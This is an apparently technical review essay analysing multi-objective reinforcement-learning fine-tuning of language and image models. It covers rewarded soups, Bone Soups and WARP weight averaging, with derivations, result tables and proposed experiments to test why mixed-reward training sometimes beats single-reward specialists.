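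μ²(1 − μ)²(MΔ₁ − Δ₂)(MΔ₂ − Δ₁) / { [μ(1 − μ)(M − 1)² + M] · [(1 − μ)Δ₁ + μΔ₂] }.

With equal preferences and both drops equal to Δ, the bound is 0 at M = 1, 0.03Δ at M = 2 and 0.17Δ at M = 10. It approaches 0.25Δ as M grows. At that limit the bound is uninformative, because the best soup is 0.25Δ below the average of the two peak rewards and no model could exceed that average.

The loss arises when the ratio of the two rewards' curvatures varies across the network, so that the best value for one weight is near the first specialist's and the best value for another is near the second's. A uniform difference in curvature causes no loss. If R₂ has four times the curvature of R₁ on every weight, M is 4 but all the λ̂ⱼ agree, and the bound is zero because MΔ₁ equals Δ₂.

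*Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* extends the analysis to reward surfaces that aren't exactly quadratic. The paper is about generating dangerous but believable traffic for testing self-driving cars. It merges two backbone models, each trained on a fixed mixture of rewards in which one dominates. One mixture weighted aggressive driving 0.9 and realism 0.1, and the other reversed the weights. The theorem also covers specialists, where the dominant reward has all the weight.

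It assumes that each reward is strongly concave, meaning that it curves downwards at a rate of at least m everywhere, and L-smooth, meaning that its slope never changes faster than L per unit of distance. Then

best possible score − best interpolated score ≤ C · ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²,

where C depends on L, m, the user's preferences and the training mixtures.

The proof starts from the fact that, for a strongly concave function, a point where the slope has size s is at most s²/(2m) below the maximum. The slope of the user's score is a combination of the slopes of the two training rewards. The theorem assumes that each model exactly maximizes its own training reward, so that reward's slope is zero at the model and at most L·d at a distance d from it. The bound therefore depends on the distance between the models.

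If training stopped early, the slope at the model would be a positive number g, and the limit would become g + L·d. The bound would then no longer shrink to zero as the two models got closer. Two models that had barely left the starting model would be very close together, so by the published bound their interpolations would be nearly optimal.

The same paper solves the quadratic case with equal curvatures exactly. If the two models are trained on 0.9/0.1 mixtures of the rewards, interpolating between them reaches the optimum for every preference weight between 0.1 and 0.9. Extrapolating with coefficients of 1.125 and −0.125 would reach the peak of a single reward, so extrapolation could equal a perfect specialist but not beat it. In the paper's experiments, however, extrapolated models had higher rewards and lower penalties than the interpolated ones. If the trained models had been exact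 maxima and the curvatures had been equal, no weights could have beaten the interpolated models on both reward and penalty, so at least one of those conditions did not hold.

### An example with two perfect specialists

Xie and colleagues argue against training specialists separately with an example that has two weights, x and y, and two rewards:

r₁ = −(x − 1)² − (y − 1)²

r₂ = −(x − 3)² − 4(y + 1)²

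The specialists are at the peaks, (1, 1) and (3, −1). For a user who weights the two rewards equally, the slope in x is zero when (x − 1) + (x − 3) = 0, so x = 2. The slope in y is zero when (y − 1) + 4(y + 1) = 0, so y = −0.6. The example also includes two backbones, which are the exact optima for 0.4r₁ + 0.6r₂ and 0.6r₁ + 0.4r₂.

| Model | Weights | r₁ | r₂ | Score at equal preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
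| Specialist for r₁ | (1, 1) | 0 | −20 | −10 |
| Specialist for r₂ | (3, −1) | −8 | 0 | −4 |
| Equal merge of the specialists | (2, 0) | −2 | −5 | −3.50 |
| Best interpolation of the specialists | (2.43, −0.43) | −4.08 | −1.63 | −2.86 |
| Backbone for 0.4r₁ + 0.6r₂ | (2.2, −0.71) | −4.38 | −0.97 | −2.67 |
| Backbone for 0.6r₁ + 0.4r₂ | (1.8, −0.45) | −2.76 | −2.63 | −2.69 |
| Equal merge of the backbones | (2, −0.58) | −3.51 | −1.69 | −2.601 |
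| True optimum | (2, −0.6) | −3.56 | −1.64 | −2.600 |

Xie and colleagues compare an equal merge of the specialists, which scores −3.50, with an equal merge of the backbones, which scores −2.601. Most of that difference comes from the merging coefficients. A soup of the specialists with coefficients chosen on validation data, as in the original method, would score −2.86, so only about 0.26 of the difference comes from being confined to the line between the specialists. The backbones also have an advantage because their training mixtures are close to what this user wants. Each backbone scores higher than every soup of the specialists even before merging.

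Both rewards in Xie and colleagues' example are quadratic, although they present it as a contrast with the quadratic rewards for which Rame and colleagues showed that soups can be optimal. Lemma 3 already allows for the loss. The best coefficient is 0.5 for x and 0.8 for y, and no soup can use both. For these numbers, the bound in Lemma 3 is 0.62, a fair guide to the actual loss of 0.26, while the 2025 bound for smooth, strongly concave rewards is 32.

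Each specialist in this example is optimal for its own reward, since no weights give r₁ or r₂ a value above 0. The example shows that merging two optimal specialists can give a poor model for someone who cares about both rewards. It is not evidence that training on one reward produces a suboptimal model for that reward.

For a user who cares only about r₁, the backbones in fact do worse than the specialist. The merging rule that Xie and colleagues use picks coefficients so that the backbones' training mixtures, multiplied by the coefficients, add up to the user's preference weights. Here that means

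3 × (0.6, 0.4) − 2 × (0.4, 0.6) = (1, 0).

Applying the same coefficients to the backbones' weights gives

3 × (1.8, −0.455) − 2 × (2.2, −0.714) ≈ (1, 0.065).

The value of x is exactly right, but y should be 1. The extrapolated model scores −0.87 on r₁, against 0 for the specialist.

The error in y arises because the optimum doesn't move linearly with the preference weights. With a weight of w on r₁, the best y is (5w − 4)/(4 − 3w), which rises by about 1.3 per unit of w around w = 0.5 but by 8 at w = 1. A straight line through two backbones trained at 0.4 and 0.6 therefore underestimates how fast y rises near w = 1.

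In this example, extrapolated backbones score lower than the specialist on the specialist's own reward, whereas the extrapolated T5-large model scored higher than the factuality specialist. The example can't explain the T5-large result because it leaves out everything that could keep a real specialist from reaching its peak, including the length of the run, the KL penalty and the noise of reinforcement learning. The claim that training on one reward gives a suboptimal model for that reward therefore needs evidence from real training.

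### How soups compared with mixed-reward training

The 2023 experiments did not directly test whether each specialist is the best model for its reward. Rame and colleagues compared the soups' front with the front from mixed-reward training. When all the weight is on one reward, mixed-reward training is the same as training the specialist, so both fronts end at the same models. Comparing the fronts' overall shapes therefore gives little evidence of whether those models could be better.

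Between the ends of the front, the soups and mixed-reward training gave similar results. On Reddit summaries, the soups were slightly ahead, with a hypervolume of 1.176 against 1.186 (smaller is better here), whereas on news summaries they had been slightly behind. On image captions, with one reward for overlap in single words (BLEU1) and another that favours covering more of the reference caption (ROUGE), both methods had a hypervolume of 0.140. The soups had the better front for images scored by two aesthetic reward models. For the simulated humanoid, with one reward for speed alone and another that also penalised large movements, a run trained on an equal blend of the two did slightly better than the soups. The soups needed only two specialists for each of these fronts, while mixed-reward training needed many more runs to serve the full range of preferences equally well.

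The soups did worse when the rewards conflicted. METEOR, a captioning score that accepts synonyms, was the exception among the captioning rewards, since fine-tuning on it lowered the others. When it was one of the two rewards, mixed-reward training beat the soups. Mixed-reward training also won when Rame and colleagues added an image-safety score to the two aesthetic rewards. The safety detector flagged low-quality images less often, so its score tended to rise as image quality fell.

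Rame and colleagues suggest that specialists for opposed rewards end up further apart, which may break connectivity, and that opposed rewards probably have more different curvatures, which loosens the bound in Lemma 3. The curvature argument is weaker, because rewards can curve in the same way even when their peaks are far apart, and then a soup loses nothing. Distance also matters in Lemma 3, because the drops Δ₁ and Δ₂ grow as the peaks move apart.

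Coverage failed in one captioning experiment even though the rewards were not strongly opposed. Rame and colleagues trained a model on an equal blend of BLEU1 and ROUGE and interpolated between it and each specialist. This gave a better front than interpolating between the two specialists, and they acknowledge that the result limits the coverage hypothesis. The geometry is the same in the two-weight example, where the best weights for different preferences lie on a curve from (1, 1) through (2, −0.6) to (3, −1). Two lines that meet at the middle point follow this curve more closely than one line between the ends.

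In later question-answering experiments, Xie and colleagues found that mixed-reward training dominated the soups on the combination of factuality, relevance and completeness. With only two of these rewards at a time, the soups covered more area, sometimes slightly and sometimes clearly, but the mixed-reward fronts had only two or three points each, which keeps their area small.

For strongly opposed rewards, Rame and colleagues proposed training one model on all the rewards together, then fine-tuning a copy of it on each reward and merging the resulting specialists.

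## Models trained on mixed rewards that beat specialists

In 2023, Rame and colleagues raised an image generator's score on one reward by mixing in the weights of a model fine-tuned on a different reward. Both rewards came from open models that score how good an image looks. The ava model was trained on AVA, a dataset of rated photographs, and the cafe model on a mix of real-life and manga images. The generator was a diffusion model with 2.2 billion weights, which turns random noise into a picture step by step.

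They first generated 10,000 images. For each reward, they discarded the lower-scoring half and fine-tuned a tenth of the generator's weights to reproduce the rest, giving higher-scoring images more influence. Then they interpolated between the two specialists' weights. Mixtures with 10% or 20% of the cafe specialist scored higher on ava than the pure ava specialist, even though the cafe specialist scored poorly on ava. They show this in a plotted curve and don't state the size of the gain when they describe it.

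The gain was probably small. Suppose the ava score follows a parabola along the line from the ava specialist to the cafe specialist, and that the mixtures beat the ava specialist at 10% and 20% of the way but not at 30%. The score then peaks between 10% and 15% of the way, where the gain is only about 1–3% of the difference in ava score between the two specialists. The two successful mixtures also share most of their weights, so they are weaker evidence than two separate successes would be.

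If the gain is real, the ava specialist was not at a peak of the ava reward, and its training helps explain why. Fine-tuning on a fixed set of images makes those images more likely but doesn't search for better ones. When each image counts in proportion to its score r(y), the best possible fit has probabilities proportional to p₀(y) · r(y) over the kept images. An image with a score of 6 is then only 1.2 times as likely as an equally common image with a score of 5, so even a perfect fit falls well short of the maximum reward. The merged model may also have benefited from more data. Each specialist trained on 5,000 images, but the two together trained on about 7,500 different ones if the two rewards were unrelated.

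Rame and colleagues also averaged the weights of five captioning specialists, and the averaged model beat the starting model on four of five scores. That comparison doesn't show whether the averaged model beat any specialist on that specialist's own reward.

### How Bone Soups trains and merges its models

Bone Soups, the method of Xie and colleagues, merges "backbone" models, each trained on a mix of the rewards, instead of specialists. With two rewards, one backbone trains on b·r₁ + (1 − b)·r₂ and the other on (1 − b)·r₁ + b·r₂, where b is above one half. (The paper calls this number β, renamed here to avoid confusion with the KL penalty's coefficient.) With n rewards there are n backbones, and each gives its main reward a weight of b and every other reward a weight of (1 − b)/(n − 1). For three rewards and b = 0.6, the first backbone trains on 0.6r₁ + 0.2r₂ + 0.2r₃.

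These numbers form a matrix B with one column per backbone. Xie and colleagues set three rules for it:

1. Each column has one dominant weight, which is the same size in every column.
2. The matrix has an inverse, so no backbone's mixture is a combination of the others'.
3. Each column sums to one.

Training specialists is the special case b = 1, where B is the identity matrix. Xie and colleagues warn against a small b because it makes the backbones too similar, which they say harms linear mode connectivity and the user's control over the result. Similar models are usually easy to interpolate, though. The more obvious danger of a small b is that the merging coefficients become very large.

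To choose b, they trained backbones with values of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 for 20% of the full training steps and kept the value with the largest hypervolume. In question answering, they chose 0.6 for all three pairs of rewards. After full training, 0.7 gave a slightly larger hypervolume for one pair and 0.8 did for another, so the short runs identified a good value, though not always the best one.

The rule that the combined training mixtures must match the user's preference weights μ then fixes the merging coefficients λ:

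Bλ = μ, so λ = B⁻¹μ.

For a user who cares only about the first of two rewards, μ is (1, 0), which gives

bλ₁ + (1 − b)λ₂ = 1

(1 − b)λ₁ + bλ₂ = 0.

From the second equation, λ₂ = −λ₁(1 − b)/b. Putting this into the first gives λ₁ · [b² − (1 − b)²]/b = 1, and b² − (1 − b)² simplifies to 2b − 1. Therefore

λ₁ = b/(2b − 1) and λ₂ = −(1 − b)/(2b − 1).

| b | Coefficient of the backbone that favours r₁ | Coefficient of the other backbone | Multiplier on error variance | Extrapolated models on an 11-point front |
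|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 3 | −2 | 13 | 8 |
| 0.7 | 1.75 | −0.75 | 3.6 | 6 |
| 0.8 | 1.33 | −0.33 | 1.9 | 4 |

The last column counts preference weights from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, the grid that Xie and colleagues used. At b = 0.6, users whose weight on r₁ is between 0.4 and 0.6 get an interpolated model or a backbone, and all other users get an extrapolated model.

Suppose each training run ends at its intended weights plus a random error, and the errors of the two runs are independent with equal variance. The merged model's error variance is then λ₁² + λ₂² times that of a single run, or 9 + 4 = 13 times at b = 0.6. Two runs from the same starting model on the same data probably have correlated errors. With a correlation of ρ, the multiplier at b = 0.6 is 13 − 12ρ, so it falls to 2.2 at ρ = 0.9 and reaches 1 only when the errors are identical. Under these assumptions, extrapolation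 between two backbones can't reduce noise. If it beats a specialist, the reason is something other than averaging out training errors, which is how merging helps when models share a reward.

Bone Soups then extrapolates a second time, away from the starting model θ₀. If θ is the model merged so far, the final model is

θ + α(θ − θ₀),

with α chosen on validation data from 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. At b = 0.6 and α = 0.3, a user who cares only about r₁ gets 3.9 times one backbone, minus 2.6 times the other, minus 0.3 times the starting model.

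### The ends of the fronts

In the T5-large experiments, Xie and colleagues paired the rewards for factuality, relevance and completeness. They trained on 2,853 questions and tested on 500. At each end of a front, a rewarded soup is a specialist, while Bone Soups produces an extrapolated model.

They report that the extrapolated models consistently outperformed the specialists and extended the fronts on both rewards. As with the ava result, the evidence is plotted fronts. When they repeated the experiment with three random seeds, Bone Soups' fronts stayed ahead of the soups' each time. Each of the three specialists appears in two of the three reward pairs, so one that happened to train poorly could lose two comparisons.

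Xie and colleagues also trained a larger model, Meta's Llama 2 7B, as a helpful assistant and as a summariser of Reddit posts. Bone Soups had better fronts than rewarded soups in these experiments too, but Xie and colleagues base their observation about specialists on the T5-large plots.

The second extrapolation makes these comparisons hard to interpret. Xie and colleagues describe applying it to their own merged models and don't say whether they also applied it to the specialists. It improved Bone Soups' front in their test on helpfulness and harmlessness, and it could account for the whole advantage at the ends of a front. In the earlier example, a KL penalty stops every run 80% of the way to its peak. If the rewards had equal curvature, merging the backbones with λ = B⁻¹μ would give exactly the specialist, and extrapolating with α = 0.25 would then move the merged model to the peak. Bone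 Soups would beat the specialist without any benefit from training on mixed rewards, and extrapolating the specialist with the same α would remove the difference.

Later papers don't settle the matter. *Merge and Guide* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses models merged by Bone Soups as the base for a method that steers the choice of each token. It comes from the same group, so it isn't an independent replication. Kong, Staab and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Soups*, went back to training one specialist per reward. A small network picks new merging coefficients for each prompt and each layer, but the coefficients can't be negative, so the method never extrapolates. They argue that the merged model can reach the Pareto front because a coefficient of 1 reproduces a specialist exactly, but this follows only if the specialist is already on the front.

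### Higher factuality from a mixed reward

Training on a mixture involves no merging, so the higher factuality it produces is easier to interpret. Xie and colleagues plotted the rewards, KL divergence and training losses for the mixed runs and the run on factuality alone. The mixed runs also scored higher on relevance and completeness. More generally, Xie and colleagues observe that adding rewards makes training more stable.

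The run on factuality alone also moved away from the starting model faster than the mixed runs, particularly those at b = 0.6 and b = 0.8. Its KL divergence reached the limit of 10 earlier, which ended the training. Xie and colleagues say that a spike in KL divergence with falling reward is a sign that a model is collapsing. They report a similar spike for a specialist in one of the other rewards, along with a higher policy loss (the quantity PPO minimises when it updates the model). They think this may show that the training had trouble converging.

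Each of these comparisons is between one run and another, so the mixed runs had no advantage from extra training runs or a choice of merging coefficients. But the curves show reward during training, and a higher reward there may not carry over to new questions.

Another experiment suggests that training on mixed rewards doesn't always beat training on a single reward. Xie and colleagues merged the backbones using the preference weights as coefficients, so the backbones were the ends of the front. This front was slightly better than the rewarded soups' front for two pairs of rewards but worse for factuality and completeness. If both backbones for that pair had beaten the specialists on both rewards, the ends of their front would have been better. The front could still have been worse in the middle, so the result is not conclusive.

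### Correcting a reward model's errors

Xie and colleagues attribute the stability of mixed training to the reward models correcting one another. One reward model sometimes gives a wrong score, and a second may offset the error. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) recommends combining reward models for a similar reason, to bring the training objective closer to the true one. The combined models can include ones that score different qualities, such as factual accuracy and completeness.

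Averaging the scores of two reward models reduces their independent errors. If those errors have equal variance, a 0.6/0.4 mixture of the scores has 52% of the error variance of one model. This should help a model write answers that are actually more factual. But Xie and colleagues measured factuality with the same reward model used to train the specialist, so their measurements included that reward model's errors.

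Suppose the factuality model gives a false sentence a high score. A specialist that learns to write this sentence gets a higher factuality score. If a second reward discourages the sentence, a model trained on both rewards becomes more truthful, but its factuality score falls. The specialist would then score higher on factuality than the mixed-reward model, which is the opposite of what Xie and colleagues found. Errors in the factuality model could still explain their result indirectly, if erratic scores make training unstable and a second reward stabilizes it.

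Some evidence suggests that the advantage extends beyond the proxy. Xie and colleagues had GPT-4 grade answers for factuality and relevance, and Bone Soups beat rewarded soups across the preferences they tried. They did no human evaluation. GPT-4's grades support the claim that Bone Soups produces better answers, but they can't isolate the cause, because the graded models differ in training, merging coefficients and possibly the second extrapolation.

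### Correlated rewards as an extra signal

A second reward may also help because it encourages the same behaviour as the first and is easier to learn from. Brys, Nowé and colleagues found a case of this in a traffic simulation (*Combining Multiple Correlated Reward and Shaping Signals by Measuring Confidence*, 2014). Four sets of traffic lights each learned when to change, either to maximise throughput (the number of cars that get through) or to minimise the average delay. Timings that are good for one goal are also good for the other. The results below are averages over 100 runs, taken at the end of training.

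| Trained on | Throughput | Average delay in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Throughput only | 1.46 | 55.3 |
| Delay only | 1.72 | 38.9 |
| Weighted sum of both, with tuned weights | 1.72 | 38.8 |
| Choice between the two at every decision | 1.73 | 38.6 |

The throughput specialist had the lowest throughput of all the models, and training on delay alone gave 18% more. The throughput specialist took much longer to start improving, so the problem seems to have been slow learning. Combining the rewards helped much less with delay, where the specialist already learned well. The weighted sum's final delay was less than 0.1 seconds shorter than the delay specialist's, which isn't a significant difference.

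In the last row, the lights kept separate estimates of future throughput and future delay. For each decision, they used whichever estimates more confidently distinguished changing from not changing. After learning, the lights in one run that Brys and colleagues examined used the throughput estimates over 70% of the time. Throughput was therefore informative in most traffic conditions, even though it was a poor signal to learn from alone.

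In their other experiment, Brys and colleagues added signals to the reward without changing the best strategy. Two simulated predators get a reward of 1 when one of them catches the prey and 0 otherwise. The added signals, or hints, reward the predators for getting closer to the prey, surrounding it or spreading out. Each hint adds reward for progress and subtracts the same amount for undoing it, apart from a discount for time, and rewards of this form don't change which strategies are optimal. *Multi-Objectivization of Reinforcement Learning Problems by Reward Shaping* (Brys, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2014) describes a general way to turn one reward into several by adding a different hint to each copy of it.

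After 1,000 hunts, predators trained only on catches needed 117 steps to catch the prey. With the hint about distance they needed 90, and with a method that chose among all three hints they needed 88. The hints didn't change which strategy was best, so the predators trained only on catches must not have learned the best strategy they could. Without rescaling, the hint about distance outweighed the real reward, and the predators needed 452 steps.

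These experiments show that a learner trained with an auxiliary reward can beat a specialist on the specialist's own reward. But the learners were small and started from scratch, whereas a language model can already give good answers before fine-tuning. The rewards in question answering also sometimes conflict. Xie and colleagues note that a complete answer is likely to contain some irrelevant material, while a very relevant one may leave things out. Correlation between relevance and completeness is therefore a poor explanation for any gain on those two rewards.

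The theory of exact optima limits what extra signal can do. If every run reached the maximum of its penalised objective, the average of r₁ would rise with 1/β at a rate equal to the covariance between r₁ and the training reward. For the mixture b·r₁ + (1 − b)·r₂, that rate is

b · Var(r₁) + (1 − b) · Cov(r₁, r₂).

Training on r₁ alone increases r₁ at a rate of Var(r₁), so the mixture is faster only if Cov(r₁, r₂) is larger than Var(r₁). This is possible only if r₂ has a larger variance than r₁, in which case the mixture acts like a weaker KL penalty. No policy can achieve a higher expected r₁ than the exact specialist at the same KL divergence, so a benefit at equal KL divergence must come from imperfect learning or from better performance on new prompts.

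Specialists may plausibly learn their reward imperfectly, and the best reward to train on may differ from the reward that matters. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) cites several experiments in which more accurate reward models didn't lead to stronger language models. The factuality reward model may therefore not be the best one to train on for factuality, even though it ranks answers perfectly by its own standard. The frequency of scores may matter too. In Xie and colleagues' setup, the relevance model scores each part of a sentence, the factuality model scores each sentence and the completeness model gives one score for the whole answer. A completeness specialist has to learn from a single score for up to 200 tokens, so a second reward with more frequent scores could help it learn.

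A second reward for completeness could also raise the total factuality reward by encouraging longer answers, without making any sentence more accurate. The factuality reward adds up over sentences, so during training an answer with six correct sentences earns twice as much as one with three. Comparing the models' answer lengths and shares of correct sentences would show whether this happened.

### Better exploration

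Reinforcement learning can only reinforce answers that the model writes, so a specialist that settles early on one kind of answer may never try better ones. Xie and colleagues suggest that models trained on a single objective may not fully explore the possible rewards. They compare their mixtures to Exp3.P, an algorithm for choosing repeatedly among options with unknown rewards. The algorithm sometimes picks an option at random to keep learning about all of them.

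The comparison with Exp3.P is loose, because Exp3.P's random choices guarantee that every option gets tried. Mixing two rewards changes which answers training reinforces but doesn't make the model try any particular answer. The mixture might preserve variety by keeping the model closer to the starting model for longer, which fits the slower growth in KL divergence, but a stronger KL penalty on the specialist would have a similar effect. The training curves that Xie and colleagues describe don't show how varied the answers were, so they give little direct support for exploration as the cause.

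Exploration can't explain the ava result, because both image specialists learned from a fixed set of images that the generator had made before fine-tuning.

### Early stopping and poor tuning

The factuality specialist's training stopped early because the model had moved too far from the starting model, as measured by KL divergence. The early stop therefore doesn't show that the specialist would have caught up with more training. A well-trained specialist with a KL divergence that high should also have a high reward.

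A rough calculation shows how large the specialist's lead should have been. If the starting model's factuality scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the exact optimum at a KL divergence of K has an average score σ√(2K) above the starting model's. At K = 10, that is a gain of 4.5σ. The exact optimum for a 0.6/0.4 mixture of factuality and an unrelated reward with the same spread gains 83% as much factuality at any given divergence, so at K = 5 its gain would be 2.6σ. Real rewards are bounded and don't follow a normal distribution that far from the mean, but the specialist should still have been ahead when it stopped. It was behind, which implies that much of its movement before early stopping didn't raise the reward.

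The inefficiency could come from the settings. Xie and colleagues list one learning rate and one KL coefficient, 0.3, for all the question-answering runs, but the same coefficient is not equally strong for every reward. The objective for the mixture at b = 0.6 is

0.6r₁ + 0.4r₂ − 0.3 · KL = 0.6 · (r₁ + 0.67r₂ − 0.5 · KL).

Relative to the weight on factuality, the KL coefficient was therefore 0.5 in the mixed run and 0.3 in the specialist run. This stronger penalty would have kept the mixed model closer to the starting model even if the second reward had carried no useful information. That alone could account for some of the difference in stability, and a specialist can also be trained with a stronger penalty.

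The specialist also received less tuning and less compute. For each pair of rewards, Bone Soups tests three values of b on two backbones for 20% of the steps, which takes as much compute as 1.2 full runs. Training the two final backbones brings the total to 3.2 runs for its factuality model, compared with one for the specialist, although the same runs also served every other preference. Xie and colleagues describe no comparable search over the specialist's penalty, learning rate or stopping point.

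The choice of b probably didn't matter much, since they report better fronts than the rewarded soups' at all three values. They also tried eight other mixing matrices chosen at random, and every one ranked above rewarded soups on each pair of rewards. It's unlikely that so many mixtures won because of lucky choices of b. But if they were all compared with the same few specialists, one badly tuned set of specialists would be enough to explain the pattern.

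Poor tuning fits the training curves best of the explanations considered here. The specialist's KL divergence rose quickly, its reward fell as the model began to collapse, and the mixture had a stronger effective penalty. An extra signal from the second reward may also have contributed. The experiments can't separate the two contributions to the gain, because adding a second reward changed both the strength of the penalty and the information in the training signal.

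### Runs that would separate the explanations

Several more training runs, each changing one thing about the factuality specialist, could separate these causes. Each model should be tested on a fresh set of questions and run with several random seeds.

| Change to the specialist's training | What it would mean if the specialist caught up |
|---|---|
| Raise the KL coefficient from 0.3 to 0.5, or lower the learning rate | The original run was poorly tuned |
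| Keep the settings but remove the KL limit | Early stopping held the specialist back |
| Add a second factuality model, trained on different data | A second opinion on factuality makes up for errors in the first |
| Sample more varied answers during training | The specialist explored too little |
| Add relevance scores shuffled among answers to the same question | The second reward helped without giving useful information |

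The shuffled scores have the same spread as the real ones and reduce the weight on factuality by the same amount, but they no longer indicate which answers are relevant. If the real mixture beat the shuffled one at the same KL divergence, the information in the relevance scores would be responsible. If the two did equally well, the benefit would have to come from the lower weight on factuality or from the added noise.

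The most useful test for the extrapolated models would be to apply Xie and colleagues' second extrapolation to the specialists, choosing α on the same validation questions. This needs no new training. If the specialists then matched Bone Soups at the ends of the fronts, Bone Soups' advantage there would come from extrapolating past the starting model rather than from mixing rewards. If Bone Soups still did better, the remaining gap would have to come from how the backbones were trained or merged.

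## Averaging models trained on the same reward

If two models train on the same reward from the same starting model, and the average of their weights scores higher on that reward than either model, then neither run reached the best weights for that reward. A second reward can't explain the improvement, because only one was used. The experiments with mixed rewards lack this comparison. If averaging two factuality specialists raised factuality as much as adding a relevance reward does, the relevance reward would be unnecessary for that gain.

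### How averaging cancels errors

Assume that the reward falls in proportion to the squared distance from its peak θ*, and that run i ends at θ* + eᵢ, where eᵢ is its error. The average of M runs then misses the peak by the average of their errors, whose expected squared length is

E‖(1/M) Σ eᵢ‖² = (1/M²) [ Σᵢ E‖eᵢ‖² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ E(eᵢ · eⱼ) ].

Let S be the expected squared length of one run's error and ρ the correlation between the errors of two runs. The first sum has M terms of size S, and the second has M(M − 1) terms of size ρS. Dividing by M² gives

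expected loss of the average = [ ρ + (1 − ρ)/M ] × expected loss of one run.

| Correlation ρ | 2 runs | 5 runs | Very many runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.90 |

Training runs differ in prompt order and sampled answers, which causes independent errors that averaging reduces. But if a KL penalty or a short training budget stops every run at the same distance from the peak, averaging leaves that shortfall in place, and only extrapolation or further training could remove it.

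Averaging two runs doesn't always beat training the specialist twice and keeping the better run. The result depends on how many directions in weight space affect the loss. If one direction causes all the loss and the errors are independent and normally distributed, the better of two runs has 36% of a single run's expected loss, while the average has 50%. If 10,000 directions matter equally, every run has nearly the same loss, so choosing the better one reduces the expected loss by less than 1%, while averaging still halves it.

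Independent errors could also explain why adding 10% or 20% of the cafe specialist's weights raised the ava score in the image-generation experiment. At those proportions, the loss from independent errors falls to 82% and 68% of its level in the ava specialist alone (0.9² + 0.1² and 0.8² + 0.2²). Moving towards the cafe specialist also adds loss, but for small steps the added loss grows with the square of the step, while the reduction grows in proportion to it. In the quadratic model, then, if the ava run misses its peak only through random error, adding a small enough share of any separately trained model's weights should raise the ava score. Merging two separately trained ava specialists would show whether the cafe reward contributed anything more.

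The same argument may apply to the Reddit summaries, where soups slightly outperformed mixed-reward training, because an equal soup averages two runs and each mixed-reward model comes from only one. Rame and colleagues also came close to averaging runs on a single reward in their 2023 experiments with an assistant. They averaged four models, each trained with a different reward model. All four reward models judged whether an answer was adequate, but they differed in architecture and training. The average gave a good trade-off between the four scores, but we can't tell from it how well an average of four runs on just one of those reward models would have done.

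### A moving anchor for the KL penalty

In *WARP*, Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024) tested averaging the weights of models trained on the same reward. They built on model soups, introduced by Wortsman and colleagues in 2022, which average the weights of several fine-tuned models to improve accuracy in supervised learning. Ramé and colleagues trained Gemma 7B, an open language model from Google, to be a better conversational assistant. They used a variant of REINFORCE, which is simpler than PPO and which earlier studies had found to give more reward at the same KL divergence.

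WARP has three steps:

1. Train two or more models separately on the same reward, measuring each one's KL penalty from a moving average of its own weights.
2. Merge the trained models by spherical interpolation.
3. Interpolate the merged model back towards the starting model.

The result can then serve as the starting model for another round.

In the first step, the moving average starts at the starting model's weights. After every training step, it becomes

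0.99 × its previous value + 0.01 × the current weights.

The anchor trails the model by about 100 steps on average, out of 9,000, so the KL penalty slows the model's movement but doesn't hold it near the starting model. The formula for the penalised optimum shows how moving the anchor weakens the penalty. If training reached the exact optimum for a coefficient β, and that optimum then became the new anchor, a second exact optimum would be proportional to p₀(y) exp(2r(y)/β), which is the optimum for a penalty half as strong. After k such replacements, the effective coefficient would be β/(k + 1).

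With the usual fixed anchor, the reward levelled off at about −0.62 for β = 0.1 and about −0.46 for β = 0.01. Without any penalty, the KL divergence reached the limit of 200 within about 1,000 steps, and Ramé and colleagues attribute most of the resulting reward to exploiting flaws in the reward model. The moving anchor gave a better trade-off between reward and KL divergence than the fixed-anchor runs, although the run with β = 0.01 matched it at low divergence. A levelled-off training curve is therefore poor evidence that a specialist has reached its peak reward, since the same network went on to score higher with a different anchor.

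Other researchers use moving anchors too. *BOND* (2024) trains a model to imitate the best of several of its own answers, with a moving average of the model's weights as the anchor. Google used this method to fine-tune released models, including Gemma 1.1 and CodeGemma 1.1. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) uses a moving anchor in reinforcement learning for language models. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), a 9-billion-weight Gemma model learns from comparisons between its own answers. Each update raises an answer's probability if it is more likely than not to win the comparison, while a KL term pulls the model towards the moving average of its weights. These methods stabilise a single run and don't require merging separate runs.

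### Merging separate runs

Ramé and colleagues gave the separate runs the same reward, starting model and settings, and varied only the order of the prompts. Let δ₁ and δ₂ be the changes in weights that the two runs made, and Ω the angle between them. Spherical interpolation gives

θ₀ + [ sin((1 − λ)Ω) / sin Ω ] δ₁ + [ sin(λΩ) / sin Ω ] δ₂,

calculated separately for each of the network's 28 layers. If the two changes are equally long, the merged change has that length too. An ordinary average is shorter, because the changes point in different directions and partly cancel.

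The angles were close to 90°. At exactly 90° and λ = 0.5, spherical interpolation multiplies each change by 0.707, compared with 0.5 for an ordinary average, so the spherical merge lies 1.41 times as far from the starting model. Its weights are 0.707 times those of each trained model minus 0.414 times those of the starting model. The negative coefficient means that the method extrapolates, even though it is called interpolation.

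The merged models had higher rewards than the separately trained ones, and the reward was highest at λ = 0.5 after the full 9,000 steps. Spherical merging also raised the KL divergence slightly. Ordinary averaging affected the reward less but clearly lowered the KL divergence.

A rough calculation reproduces this pattern. Suppose that the reward rises in proportion to the change in weights, that each run gains G, and that KL divergence grows with the square of the distance from the starting model. If the two changes are equally long and at right angles, then:

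| Model | Gain in reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| One run | G | 1 |
| Ordinary average | G | 0.5 |
| Spherical merge | 1.41G | 1 |
| One run, with its change scaled by 1.41 | 1.41G | 2 |

The last row shows why a higher reward alone doesn't prove that averaging cancelled errors. In this calculation, scaling up a single run's change would give the same gain but at twice the KL divergence, so the advantage of merging is that it gives more reward for the same divergence.

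When Ramé and colleagues moved merged models back towards the starting model by varying amounts, the resulting models consistently had more reward at a given KL divergence than checkpoints from the separate runs. The separate runs must therefore have fallen short of the exact penalised optimum, which has the most reward possible at its KL divergence.

Equal coefficients were the default, so these results largely avoid the selection bias from trying many merging coefficients. Merging up to five models improved the trade-off further. The plots for different numbers of models show the spread over five experiments. Adding models mostly raised the reward with spherical merging and mostly lowered the KL divergence with ordinary averaging.

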